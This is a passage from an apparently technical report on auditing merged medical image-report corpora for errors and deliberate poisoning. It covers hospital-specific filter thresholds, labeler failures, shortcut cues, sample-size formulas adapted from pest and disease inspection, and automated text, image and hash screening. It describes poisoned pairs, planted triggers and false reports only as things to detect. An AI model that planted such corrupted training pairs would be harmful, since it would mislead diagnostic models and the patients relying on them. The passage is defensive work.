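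| Identifying details in the text | Three underscores in their place | Invented names and dates in their place | Regional image bank removed them | Replacement names, altered ID numbers and shifted dates |
| Other changes to the text | Removed signatures and page headers | Few, original structure kept | Removed accents, common words and word endings | Dropped reports that lacked a section |
| Images | Original format, with black boxes over suspected identifiers | Original format and PNG | Full size, with rescaled brightness | PNG at a quarter of the original dimensions |

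PadChest's text would look damaged to anyone expecting ordinary Spanish, because Bustos and colleagues removed common words. They deliberately kept "sin", "no", "ni" and "con" (without, no, nor and with), so denials of a finding remained.

### Label tools lose accuracy away from home

A label-extraction tool may do well at one hospital and poorly at another. The CheXpert labeler uses hand-written rules to mark each of 14 findings as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. *CheXpert++* (McDermott, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) cites two tests of it, one by its Stanford developers on 1,000 reports and one on 687 Boston reports.

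| What the tool had to recognise | F1 score, Stanford | F1 score, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| The report mentions the finding | 0.948 | 0.874 |
| The report denies the finding | 0.899 | 0.565 |
| The report is uncertain about it | 0.770 | 0.470 |

The tool still detected most mentions in Boston, but it classified much less accurately whether the radiologist had confirmed, denied or doubted the finding. Different teams ran the two tests, so part of the drop may come from how each team decided the correct answers. Still, a check that compares the tool's labels with the images would probably raise many more false alarms in Boston.

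Errors by the tool also explain many of the doubtful labels in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. For 71 MIMIC-CXR images, at least one of the two radiologists disagreed with the label. In 61 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist, which means the tool had extracted the wrong label from a correct report.

A labeler's performance also depends on which section of the report it processes. On Stanford reports, another tool, CheXbert, scored 0.93 on the impression but 0.65 on the findings, so a hospital that shares only findings may get worse labels from the same program. In *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023), a German version of the CheXpert labeler missed considerably more collapsed lungs in one of its two test sets than in the other. A few reports also described several images, so a label could belong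 to a different scan.

### What a pooled threshold gets wrong

Suppose a merged corpus has 990,000 long reports from large hospitals and 10,000 one-line reports from a small hospital whose radiologists write briefly. If someone removes the shortest 1% to get rid of damaged reports, they will remove every report from the small hospital and none from the others.

The same filter can miss real corruption. Suppose someone at the small hospital replaced 75 of its one-line reports with false reports of 80 words. Anyone who worked there would find them strange, but 80 words is an ordinary length in the merged corpus, so the filter would keep them and delete the hospital's 9,925 genuine reports.

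Setting the limits separately for each hospital avoids both errors here. If a reviewer flags the shortest 0.5% and the longest 0.5% of each hospital's reports, the total is still 10,000, but only 100 are from the small hospital, and its 50 longest are all false. These limits always flag the same share of reports, however clean or corrupted a hospital's data are, so reviewers should use them to choose which reports to read first, not which ones to delete.

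Real collections differ enough to cause the same problem. Impressions average 71 tokens at Stanford and about 11 in ReXGradient-160K. A limit that flags impressions of 34 tokens or fewer would flag the shortest tenth of Stanford's. It would flag at least two thirds of ReXGradient's, because with an average of 11, no more than a third of them can reach 34. The two teams may have counted tokens differently, but probably not differently enough to explain such a large difference.

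Excluding reports with missing sections can affect hospitals just as unevenly. Jeong and colleagues excluded studies without a findings section, which their tests required. This kept 88% of the Boston studies (2,882 of 3,269) but only 31% of the Stanford ones (61 of 200). Zhang and colleagues also dropped reports that lacked a section when they built ReXGradient-160K, but they did not report how many. Hospitals whose radiologists routinely skip a section may be under-represented in that dataset.

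More sophisticated scores can have the same weakness. Jeong and colleagues used GREEN, an automatic score that compares an AI-written report with a radiologist's. In one example, the AI report's score fell from 0.833 to 0 when they replaced the radiologist's report with a shorter version with the same meaning. Banerjee and colleagues tested seven automatic scores, and six changed significantly at all six hospitals when only the style of the radiologists' reports changed. The seventh used GPT-4 to compare the reports line by line.

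Those scores compare one text with another. Corpus checks more often use a pair agreement score, which measures how well a text fits its image and is usually computed by another model. If that model learned mainly from long English reports, it may give low scores to correct pairs from a hospital whose reports are short or translated. The threshold for this score should therefore also be set separately for each hospital.

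### Which patients a filter removes

Hospitals treat different patients, so a filter that removes a hospital's records can also remove a group of patients. If the small hospital in the example treated children and supplied 8,000 of the corpus's 12,000 reports on children, removing the shortest 1% of all the corpus's reports would delete two thirds of those on children.

Very ill patients' records are at risk of being filtered out even within one hospital. These patients are more likely to have portable films, which can be poorly positioned, and short reports that mention no change. A filter for blurred images and another for uninformative text could each remove a modest number of pairs but together remove much of the intensive care data.

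No published study appears to have measured this loss in a medical image-text corpus, but it is easy to check for before deleting anything. CheXpert Plus records age, sex, race, insurance type and whether the patient needs an interpreter, so its users can compare the share of pairs a filter would remove from each group. If it would remove 1% of all pairs but 9% of those from patients who need an interpreter, someone should read a sample of that 9% before deleting them.

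### When a model learns to recognise the hospital

Differences between hospitals can also mislead the model itself. In an early study, Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from three institutions. *CheXpedition* (2020) reports that models trained at one institution failed to generalise to others, and *CheXternal* (2021) describes the models as relying partly on cues specific to the institution. Such a cue could be a stamp, a black box or the way a scanner renders grey.

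Recognising the hospital helps a model predict disease when disease rates differ between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 films each, with pneumonia on 300 films from the first and 20 from the second. A program that read only the hospital's stamp, ignored the lungs, and rated every film from the first hospital as more suspicious would rank a random pneumonia film above a random film without pneumonia 76% of the time, counting ties as half.

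Recorded rates do differ this much. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports the label "No finding" on 33.3% of its MIMIC-CXR training films and 8.9% of those from Stanford's CheXpert. Cloudy areas in the lungs were labelled on 22.4% of the MIMIC-CXR films and 49.4% of the CheXpert films. Differences in patients, reporting habits and labelling tools may all contribute to these gaps, and a model can exploit the gaps whatever their cause.

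Later results were more encouraging. *CheXternal* took eight models trained on Stanford films and tested them on 420 films from the US National Institutes of Health, and none did significantly worse than radiologists. *CheXpedition* also found that models trained at Stanford worked at another institution without extra training. But these models learned from a single hospital's films, so recognising the hospital couldn't help them during training. That shortcut is more useful in a merged corpus, so these results don't show that merged corpora are safe.

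In such a corpus, a site mark can become the kind of unplanned trigger that Jin and colleagues warned about. If most films stamped "MICU" show pneumonia, a model may learn to report pneumonia whenever it detects the stamp. The report text contains cues too, such as the three underscores in Boston reports, which reveal the source as clearly as a stamp would.

Unlike a planted trigger, an unplanned one may come entirely from correct pairs. Intensive care patients do get more pneumonia, so deleting the stamped films would remove true examples of very ill patients. It is fairer to compare stamped and unstamped films from the same unit. If the reports on the two groups still differ sharply, mislabelling or poisoning becomes more likely.

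### Choosing strata

To make comparisons like this, a corpus owner divides the corpus into strata, each with its own limits and its own sample. A stratum might be one hospital's chest X-rays from one reporting system. Someone has to record the following fields for every pair before the hospital's data are added to the corpus, because they are hard to recover later.

| What to record | What it can explain |
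|---|---|
| Hospital, department and type of examination | Different illnesses and report lengths |
| Month or quarter, noted before anyone shifts the dates | New staff, software or templates |
| Reporting system, template, language and any translation | Missing sections and odd wording |
| Codes for the author and reviewer, and whether the report is a draft, final or corrected | Personal style and contradictory text |
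| Scanner maker, view, portable or fixed machine, image size and compression | Heart size, stamps and blur |
| Versions of the de-identification, conversion and labelling programs | Black boxes, blanks and sudden changes in labels |
| Whether a radiologist or a language model wrote the text | Repeated phrases and repeated mistakes |

Public collections have only some of these fields. ReXGradient-160K includes the institution, scanner maker and a shifted date, but its published list of fields doesn't include the department or reporting system. In MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a different amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, so an outside user can't gather all the reports from one real month. They left the time of day unchanged, so a user can still separate day reports from night reports. If privacy rules keep a hospital from sharing some fields, the hospital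 may have to do the comparison itself.

A hospital's reports need separate limits when a single limit would flag very different shares of them in different departments or periods. One way to check is to set a limit that flags 1% of all the hospital's reports and compare the share flagged in each department. If it flags 5% of intensive care reports and 0.2% of outpatient reports, the two departments need separate limits. In Alicante, the content and format of reports varied widely over the years, so it would be sensible to split them by period first.

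Splitting the reports into very small strata also makes the thresholds unreliable. In a stratum of 200 reports, the shortest 1% is two reports. With 95% confidence, anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.8% of similar reports could fall below a limit based on those two. With 10,000 reports, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Small strata should be merged with ones that share their language, reporting system and type of examination. Putting them together in a group called "other" would recreate the pooled threshold on a smaller scale. If a small hospital resembles no other, someone can read all of its reports.

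The strata should also be based on recorded facts such as department and date, not on the features the check will examine. If someone notices 75 films with a bright dot and puts them in their own stratum, every film in that stratum has a dot, so none looks unusual.

### Building a profile of normal text and images

Each stratum then needs a profile, a set of measurements that describes its ordinary pairs. For text, these can include the length of each section, the most common sentences, and how often radiologists express doubt, mention earlier scans or add corrections. For images, they can include size, brightness, view, and the position of any stamps or boxes. To describe how text and images relate, the profile should also include the rate of each diagnosis and the usual pair agreement scores.

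For a measurement such as length, a simple score for how unusual a report is would be

$$d = \frac{|x - m|}{r}$$

where $x$ is the report's length, $m$ is the median length in its stratum and $r$ is the median distance of the stratum's reports from $m$. At the one-line hospital, with a median of 10 words and a typical distance of 2, a report of 80 words scores 35. At a large hospital with a median of 90 words and a typical distance of 25, the same report scores 0.4. Medians are safer here than averages because a few extreme reports hardly move them.

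A profile should also record how these measurements change over time. A report that never mentions pneumonia is ordinary, so scoring reports one at a time would not flag it. If the share of reports that mention pneumonia halves in the month after a new conversion script is introduced, all of that month's reports need checking.

### If the corruption was there first

Any profile built from already corrupted data includes that corruption in its baseline. Medians help only while the corrupted pairs are a minority of their stratum. In the Boston sample that Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues reviewed, almost none of the enlarged hearts were labeled as enlarged. In a profile based on those labels, a correct label for an enlarged heart would look like the exception.

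One option is to build the profile from a subset that people have checked. Physicians labelled 27% of the PadChest reports by hand, for example. But those reports date from 2014 to 2017, while the collection begins in 2009 and its format changed over time, so they may not represent the older reports well. The physicians also worked from the text, so their labels can't be used to detect a false report. A trusted subset for a corpus check should cover every stratum, and radiologists should compare its reports with the original images. A senior doctor's signature is not enough, because signed reports in Kunming still had a 4.6% error rate.

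Another approach is to compare hospitals that treat similar patients. If one reports far fewer enlarged hearts than the others, someone should look at its films, although the difference may be real. The comparison misses faults that the hospitals share, such as a labeling program that misreads the same phrase everywhere.

Some checks don't depend on a hospital's profile. An image with the heart on the wrong side, or a report that denies fluid in one sentence and describes it in the next, is worth reviewing however common it is at that hospital. False reports that read well and have been in the hospital's records from the start can pass all of these automated comparisons. To find them, someone has to read a random sample of reports alongside the images.

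## Choosing how many pairs to sample and from where

The size of that random sample depends mainly on the planning target, the smallest number of corrupted pairs that the check has to detect. Plant and livestock inspectors can't check every crate or animal, so they long ago worked out formulas for sample size, and these apply directly to a corpus. Dividing the sample among hospitals and deciding what counts as one unit take more judgement.

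### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose a corpus has $N$ pairs, $K$ of them corrupted, and a reviewer draws $n$ pairs at random without drawing any pair twice. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, and $\binom{N-K}{n}$ of them contain no corrupted pair. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric formula, and it is enough if the reviewer recognises every corrupted pair. Real reviewers miss some. If $s$ is the sensitivity of the check, a sample with $x$ corrupted pairs passes unnoticed with probability $(1-s)^x$. Averaging over every possible $x$ gives

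$$P = 1-\sum_{x=0}^{K}\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}(1-s)^x$$

Vets face the same problem when they test part of a herd with an imperfect blood test. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, published an exact solution but called it inconvenient to compute. A simpler route is to follow one corrupted pair. The reviewer draws it with probability $n/N$ and then notices it with probability $s$, so it escapes with probability $1-sn/N$. Treating the $K$ pairs as independent gives

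$$P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{s\,n}{N}\right)^{K} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \approx \frac{N}{s}\left(1-(1-P)^{1/K}\right)$$

In a corpus of 1,000,000 pairs with 250 corrupted ones, a reader who recognizes every corrupted pair needs to examine about 11,900 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. On average, the sample will contain about three corrupted pairs. At this size the approximation differs from the exact formula by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A reader who notices only half of the corrupted pairs needs to examine about 23,800 for the same chance.

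| Corrupted pairs in a million | Sample for 95% detection, perfect reader | Sample if the reader notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 632,000 | Impossible |
| 15 | 181,000 | 362,000 |
| 75 | 39,200 | 78,300 |
| 250 | 11,900 | 23,800 |
| 300 | 9,900 | 19,900 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 300 | 600 |

Random review can't reliably catch the smallest attacks. If a corpus contains three corrupted pairs and a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each one, reading the whole corpus gives only an 87.5% chance of catching at least one.

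The sample also has to grow with the corpus when the target is a fixed number of corrupted pairs. Finding at least one of 250 takes about 1,900 studies in a collection of 160,000, such as ReXGradient-160K, and about 624,000 pairs in one of 52.4 million, such as Loom52M. APHIS, the US animal-health agency, explains the same effect in *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*. With a test that catches 86% of infected animals, finding at least one of 10 infected animals means testing 59 out of 200 or 300 out of 1,000, about 30% of the herd in each case. When the target is a percentage, the sample stays about the same size in any large herd. Finding an infection that affects 10% of the animals takes 33 tests in a herd of 1,000 or 100,000.

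Sensitivity also depends on which part of the pair the reviewer examines. Suppose 200 of the 250 corrupted pairs have a false report and an unaltered image. A reviewer who checks only the images in 11,900 pairs could detect corruption only in the other 50, and the chance of finding any falls from 95% to about 45%. Checking 58,200 images would restore it to 95%, but the reviewer would still miss all 200 false reports.

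### Three bad pairs among hundreds of ordinary errors

These formulas give the chance of flagging at least one corrupted pair, but a reviewer could flag one and still take it for an ordinary mistake rather than an attack. If ordinary mistakes affected 4.6% of pairs, the rate found in signed reports in Kunming, a sample of 11,900 pairs would contain about 550 of them and three poisoned pairs.

Inspectors often use an acceptance number of zero, so one infested plant in the sample triggers action. That rule suits a pest that should not be there at all, but it would reject almost every hospital corpus if it covered every kind of error. It makes more sense for a narrow class of findings, such as a clearly visible pneumonia paired with a report of normal lungs. APHIS's formula also assumes that there are no false positives, and APHIS recommends confirming positive tests before acting on them. *A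 new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2024) presents a free calculator that allows for both false positives and missed cases.

### What published audits could have found

Checking a sample of 11,900 pairs would be a lot of work but feasible. For *3D-RAD* (2025), eight graduate students with medical knowledge each scored 75 question-and-answer pairs in 1.5 to 2 hours, or 72 to 96 seconds per pair. At that speed, 11,900 pairs would take 240 to 320 hours. The students had the clinical reports beside them and scored each pair on five scales, so a radiologist comparing images with reports may work at a different pace. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, one radiologist checked 10,000 real studies for confusion between left and right, but reviewed only the doctors' orders and reports, not the images.

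Most published audits of medical image-text data are much smaller and were meant to estimate common errors. Nievas Offidani and Delrieux, in *Dataset of clinical cases, images, image labels and captions*, looked for faults such as an image assigned to the wrong patient. The reviewers for *PhenoLIP* (2026) judged whether panels cut from journal figures had the right text. For *CliQ-RRG* (2026) and *MedLVR* (2026), experts judged machine-generated questions and answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MedPMC*, had five annotators check each image's type. The last column below shows how a random sample of the same size would perform in the million-pair example with a perfect reader.

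| Audit | Sample | Result | Chance of including any of 250 corrupted pairs in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nievas Offidani and Delrieux | 153 images | 86% without problems, 1% with the wrong patient | 4% |
| *PhenoLIP* | 300 pairs | 92.7% correctly aligned | 7% |
| *CliQ-RRG* | 500 question-and-answer pairs | 0.4% with an invented finding | 12% |
| *MedLVR* | 1,200 question-and-answer pairs | 91.7% met all four criteria | 26% |
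| Kim and colleagues | 2,906 images | 95.3% medically relevant | 52% |

These audits can show whether a production process works, but a good result does almost nothing to rule out a few hundred poisoned pairs. The 52% also overstates the chance of detection, because a poisoned X-ray is still a medical image and would have passed.

Kim and colleagues also checked 432 images from BIOMEDICA, the archive behind Loom52M, and found that 80.3% were not medical, many of them graphs and charts. If a million-pair corpus had the same mix, about 197,000 of its images would be medical. A reviewer concerned about false diagnoses could set aside the non-medical images and read about 2,350 of the remaining pairs to find at least one of 250 corrupted medical pairs. This works only if the program that sorts the images doesn't label the corrupted ones as non-medical, so the reviewer would also need to check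 a small sample of the discarded images.

### Small hospitals and very large ones

Proportional sampling takes the same share of pairs from every hospital. In the example, sampling 1.19% gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 corrupted pairs, whether they all come from one hospital or are spread across fifty.

Proportional sampling often misses corruption concentrated in a small hospital's data. Suppose a hospital contributes 1,000 pairs and 50 of them are corrupted. Proportional sampling takes 12 of its pairs, with a 46% chance of including a corrupted one. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the international standard for inspecting plant shipments, warns against fixed percentages for the same reason. If 10% of a shipment is infested, a 2% sample has a 35% chance of detecting the infestation in a shipment of 200 units and a 99.8% chance in one of 3,000.

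If 5% of a hospital's pairs are corrupted, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The chance of drawing 59 good pairs in a row is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) gives the same sample size for inspecting large shipments for pests, and 57 for a shipment of 1,000 units. If the inspector notices only half of the infested units, the figure for large shipments rises to 119.

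A minimum of 59 pairs per hospital enlarges the sample more when there are many small hospitals. Suppose 50 hospitals contribute 1,000 pairs each and a few large ones contribute the other 950,000. Proportional sampling would take 600 pairs from the 50 small hospitals, and the minimum raises this to 2,950. The whole sample grows by about a fifth, from 11,900 to 14,250. If the million pairs came equally from 50 hospitals, proportional sampling would already take 238 from each, and the minimum would add none. Applying the minimum to smaller strata adds more pairs, since 200 departments at 59 pairs each would need 11,800.

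Reading only the minimum of 59 pairs per hospital would be a mistake, because it catches a high error rate in a small hospital but does little against corruption that is spread thinly or hidden in a very large one. If 250 corrupted pairs were spread evenly across 50 hospitals of equal size, the minimum would find at least one of them only 52% of the time. If all 250 were in one hospital with 500,000 pairs, the 59 pairs read there would include at least one just 3% of the time, whereas the hospital's proportional share of 5,950 pairs would do so 95% of the time.

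It is therefore sensible to sample each hospital in proportion to its number of pairs, then add extra pairs from the small hospitals. Both rules are well established in inspection, and *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments* (Lane, Cannon and colleagues, 2019) addresses the related problem of shipments that contain different goods. Using the two rules together on a medical corpus is an inference. The nearest precedent is the audit for *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), in which a radiologist reviewed pairs of better and worse report texts. The team took the largest sample from the largest stratum, which had 64% of the data, but deliberately took more than a proportional share from small strata.

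A topped-up sample gives a misleading overall error rate unless someone weights the results. If $N_h$ is the number of pairs in hospital $h$, $n_h$ the number sampled there and $e_h$ the number of errors found, the estimate for the corpus is

$$\hat p=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{e_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose reviewers find 150 errors in the 2,950 pairs from the small hospitals and 11 in the 11,300 from the large ones. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 1.1%, but weighting each group by its share of the corpus gives 0.35%, because the small hospitals hold only 5% of it. Similarly, the sample in *CliQ-RRG* was balanced across 13 disease categories, so its 0.4% rate of invented findings may differ from the rate in the full set.

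### Reports, images, studies or patients

So far the sampling unit has been the image-report pair, but one report often belongs to several images. MIMIC-CXR, for example, has 377,110 images from 227,835 studies. A reviewer who draws images at random is four times as likely to pick a study with four images as a study with one. The right unit depends on the type of error. The choices below are inferred from how each error arises, because there appears to be no published comparison of sampling units for this purpose.

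| Unit | What the reviewer opens | Errors it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Report or caption | One text and all its images | False sentences, wrong labels |
| Image | One image and its text | Flipped or altered images, small marks |
| Study | Everything from one examination | Another patient's report, missing images |
| Patient | All studies in date order | Merged identities, shuffled dates, duplicates |

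*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* notes that most labelling programs assign labels to a whole study or report, so an abnormality visible only in the side view can also become a label of the front view. A team checking MIMIC-CXR should therefore use the number of reports as $N$, and would need to read about 2,700 reports to find at least one of 250 false ones.

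Corruption is harder to find when corrupted pairs are grouped and the reviewer draws whole groups. Suppose the million pairs are panels from 100,000 journal figures, ten panels to a figure, and 25 false captions have produced the 250 corrupted pairs. A reviewer who draws 11,900 separate panels has a 95% chance of including a corrupted one. A reviewer who draws 1,190 complete figures examines just as many panels but has only a 26% chance, because there are 25 bad figures to find instead of 250 bad pairs. Reaching 95% would take about 11,300 figures. Extra panels from the same figure add little to a check of whether its caption is false, so it is better to read many captions with one or two panels each than a few captions with all ten.

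Journal figures often have many panels. The multi-panel figures that Kim and colleagues processed averaged 9.2 panels, though later filters removed most of the panels. IPPC offers a formula for clustered pests, but it requires knowing how strongly the pests cluster, and inspectors usually don't. A corpus owner has more information, because the file records normally show which pairs share a figure or report.

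The same arithmetic applies to audits of the training run itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a customer can check whether a company trained a model on the agreed data by recomputing randomly chosen blocks of the training. In one example, 1,401 poisoned samples occupied as few as 22 blocks. Checking 10% of the relevant blocks would find at least one of those 22 blocks 90% of the time, whereas checking 10% of individual samples would almost certainly find a poisoned one.

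Texts that training uses more often should have a higher chance of being selected for review. Sampling pairs does this automatically. In a 1.19% sample of pairs, a caption attached to 50 images has a 45% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 1.19% if the reviewer samples the same fraction of distinct captions. Unpaired training has no fixed pairs, so the owner has to add the weighting. One way is to decide how many reports the team can read, then make each report's chance of selection proportional to the number of images that share its label. A report that training can match with 5,000 images would then be ten times as likely to be selected as one it can match with 500.

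This weighting is also an inference, based on the mechanism that Jin and colleagues described. Nobody appears to have tested whether it finds harmful reports sooner. It also leaves fewer pairs from rare diseases in the sample, so those need a separate sample.

### Reused templates and rare diagnoses

Many hospital reports repeat the same text. *Learning to diagnose common thorax diseases on chest radiographs from radiology reports* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) found 1,568 distinct templates in the reports for about 10,000 chest films from a Vietnamese provincial hospital. Eleven of them meant that the film showed nothing abnormal. Reading each template once would be a much quicker way to find a strange phrase, or a labelling rule that misreads common wording, than reading every report.

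Reviewing the distinct texts would not show whether a template belongs with a particular film. The team's program labelled 7,178 films as normal, and an attacker would attach a normal template to a film with pneumonia. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 such films among the 7,178, a perfect reader would have to compare about 416 films with their reports. A corpus with many templates therefore needs one review of the distinct texts and another of the pairs that use them.

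Rare diagnoses need a full review. In the earlier example of a rare lung disease with 12 true reports and 20 false ones, a 1.19% sample has only a 21% chance of including any of the false ones. Reading all 32 reports would take less than an hour at the pace of the *3D-RAD* reviewers, though the benefit is inferred rather than tested.

Searching for the name of the disease finds only reports that mention it, so it will miss a patient with the disease whose report someone has replaced with a normal one. A hospital can look for such cases by identifying patients from another record, such as laboratory results or diagnosis codes, and checking their films.

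### Drawing the sample

The sample has to be random and unpredictable. Taking the first files in a folder or picking files by eye does not give every pair a known chance of selection. Sampling at a fixed interval can also miss one type of pair entirely. For example, a 1.19% sample is about one pair in 84. If each figure occupies four consecutive rows, the whole figure followed by three panels, a reviewer who takes every 84th row will always land on the same position within a figure and could sample only whole figures.

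A dishonest partner could alter its records after learning which ones will be checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends that the company being audited commit to its records before the customer chooses which ones to check. The company does this by submitting hashes, short codes calculated from the records that change if anyone alters them. The same precaution makes sense for a merged corpus, though this is an inference from the auditing case. Each hospital would submit its final files and their hashes before the organiser drew the sample. The hashes would show whether a file had changed since it was submitted, but not whether it was correct to begin with.

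Reviewers can add pairs that look risky to their random sample. A study summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Significant number of wrong patient errors in radiology reports* (2015) found 67 reports with the wrong patient or a wrong dictation among 1,717,713 examinations, and portable chest X-rays had the most. At that rate, a million pairs would contain about 39 such errors, and a random sample of 11,900 would have only a 37% chance of including at least one. The true number is probably higher, since the study counted only errors that someone had noticed. Reviewers can look for more errors among portable chest X-rays and films that match more than one report. Nguyen and colleagues encountered such multiple matches when two examinations took place within 24 hours, and their radiologist chose between the reports when the descriptions differed.

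The IPPC accepts this targeted sampling when the only aim is to find a problem. It can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, so reviewers should record problems found this way separately. For the million-pair corpus with 50 small hospitals, a complete plan for a perfect reader could look like this.

| Part of the sample | Pairs | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19% from every hospital | 11,900 | Standard inspection formula, not tested on a poisoned medical corpus |
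| Extra pairs to reach 59 in each small hospital | 2,350 | Standard rule, but combining it with the first is an inference |
| All pairs for 100 rare diagnoses with about 30 pairs each | 3,000 | Inference |
| Portable films and uncertain matches | As time allows | Accepted for finding problems, but the choice of pairs is an inference |

The first three parts total about 17,250 pairs, which would take 345 to 460 hours to review at the pace of the *3D-RAD* reviewers. If reviewers notice only half of the corrupted pairs they examine, the first two parts must be roughly twice as large.

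### What a sample with no findings proves

Suppose a perfect reader examines 11,900 pairs and finds nothing wrong. There is a simple rule for this case, which the statistician James Hanley popularised in 1983 and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons. If an event has not happened in $n$ cases, its true rate is at most $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a corpus, and allowing for sensitivity, the rule becomes

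$$K_{\max}\approx\frac{3N}{s\,n}$$

The limit is about 250 corrupted pairs in the million if the reader notices every corrupted pair, and about 500 if the reader notices half of them. The clean sample is evidence against larger numbers but is compatible with any number from zero up to the limit. It is very weak evidence against an attack with three pairs, which a sample of this size would miss 96% of the time. The documentation for epiR, a software package for animal-disease surveys, likewise states that only a perfect test of every animal can prove that a population is free of disease.

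Nor does 95% confidence mean that the corpus is 95% likely to be clean. That probability depends on how likely corruption was before anyone looked. Suppose the reviewers thought there was a 10% chance that someone had planted 250 pairs and a 90% chance that nobody had planted any. After the clean sample, the chance of an attack falls to

$$\frac{0.10\times0.05}{0.10\times0.05+0.90}\approx0.6\%$$

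If they had feared an attack with three pairs instead, the chance would fall only from 10% to 9.7%.

Many reviewers would rather not guess a starting probability, but different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting answers, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. In the example, treating every error rate as equally likely beforehand gives a limit of about 250 pairs, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 160. Winkler and colleagues recommend using what is actually known. For a corpus, this may include whether outsiders could add pairs and whether earlier audits of the same hospital found problems.

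A clean result also means less if the reviewers kept sampling until they got one. Nguyen and colleagues checked a random 5% of their data, corrected any errors and repeated this until a sample had none. This is a good way to remove errors, but the final sample can't be interpreted as if it were the only one. Suppose 58 errors remain among 10,000 films, and each round corrects only the errors it finds. The first sample of 500 has a 5% chance of being clean. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one clean sample is about 30%, even though more than 40 errors would usually remain. IPPC forbids inspectors from repeating a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. A team that corrects its data should report every round and, after the last correction, draw one new sample of a size chosen in advance.

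### When new data arrive

A clean sample is evidence only about the data it was drawn from. Kim and colleagues plan to update their collection every six months and expect about a million new pairs a year. Each update of roughly 500,000 pairs is a new stratum, and finding at least one of 250 corrupted pairs in it would take a sample of about 5,950. Resampling the whole collection would mostly draw old pairs.

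The sampling rate should stay the same however small the update is. Suppose an attacker adds 50 corrupted pairs in each of five updates. A 1.19% sample of each update has a 45% chance of catching the attack in any one update and a 95% chance over all five. Someone may have already trained a model on the earlier updates before the attack is discovered, so the owner needs to record which version each model used.

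Each addition to the corpus also lowers confidence that it is clean. epiR's *Sample size to achieve a desired probability of disease freedom* describes a calculation that includes the chance of disease entering the population after the last survey. Applying this calculation to training data is an inference. If the chance of an attack was 0.6% after the clean sample and a new batch has a 2% chance of introducing one, the combined chance is about 2.6% until someone samples the new batch.

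## Screening the text, the image and their agreement

A computer can check every pair in a corpus, including the 98.8% that a random sample of 11,900 from a million would miss. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation and fix what they find, because one misfiled batch could otherwise overwhelm the more demanding checks. The order below is based on how the checks work. Nobody appears to have tested the full series on a poisoned medical corpus.

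| Check | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and source records | Lowest | Changed files, exact copies, shifted lists | Anything false from the start |
| Text compared with other text | Low | Reworded copies, odd phrases, contradictions | A false report that is consistent throughout |
| Images compared with other images | Moderate | Copies, repeated marks, regular patterns | Faint changes that differ from image to image |
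| Pair agreement score | High | Reports that clearly describe a different image | One changed word, or a debatable report on a borderline film |
| A language model that reads each pair | Highest | Specific false findings | Unknown at the low error rates of a real corpus |

### Hashes and source records

Hospitals submit hashes before sampling so that any later change can be detected. They should hash the file, the pixel values and the text separately. De-identification changes the file's hash because it rewrites the header, but the pixel hash stays the same unless the image has changed. Pixel hashes can also be compared to find exact copies. If the same image appears with several different reports, as in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, someone should review them all.

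A program can detect a report that belongs to another examination by comparing the examination number, date, body part and number of images in the image archive with those in the reporting system. Suppose 60% of a hospital's examinations are chest X-rays, in random order, and a script shifts the list of reports by one row. About 48% of the pairs would then match a chest X-ray with a report on another body part, or a chest X-ray report with an image of another body part. Comparing the body parts would expose the fault almost at once. In a corpus of chest X-rays alone, the program would have to rely on the examination numbers, dates and image counts.

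### Checking the text

A program can find near-duplicate reports by splitting each one into overlapping three-word sequences and measuring how many sequences two reports share:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If "no" is deleted from "there is no pleural effusion" in a 32-word report, and no sequence repeats, the two versions share 27 of 32 distinct sequences, so $J$ is 0.84. The search would find this pair, but a script that then deleted one "duplicate" might keep the false version. Near-duplicates that differ in a negation, a side or a number are worth comparing with their images. The method misses full paraphrases, and it flags very large numbers of genuine reports where radiologists use templates.

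Another program can look for phrases that are unusually common in one source or diagnosis. If a hospital reports 40% of its films as normal and a phrase appears in 30 reports, all of them normal, the odds of that happening by chance are about one in a trillion. But "the lungs are clear" would show the same pattern because it describes a normal film, so the program should rank the phrases and let a person set aside those whose meaning explains the link. It also has to compare reports within one stratum, or it will mostly flag phrases that reflect each hospital's house style. Testing ten million phrases at a threshold of one in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false alarms by chance.

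Contradictions are easier to interpret. A language model can judge whether the impression follows from the findings, and whether both fit the diagnosis codes. The comparison with codes is the weakest because codes often describe the whole hospital visit. For example, a patient treated for pneumonia may have a clear film by discharge. None of these checks work if someone has rewritten every section to agree.

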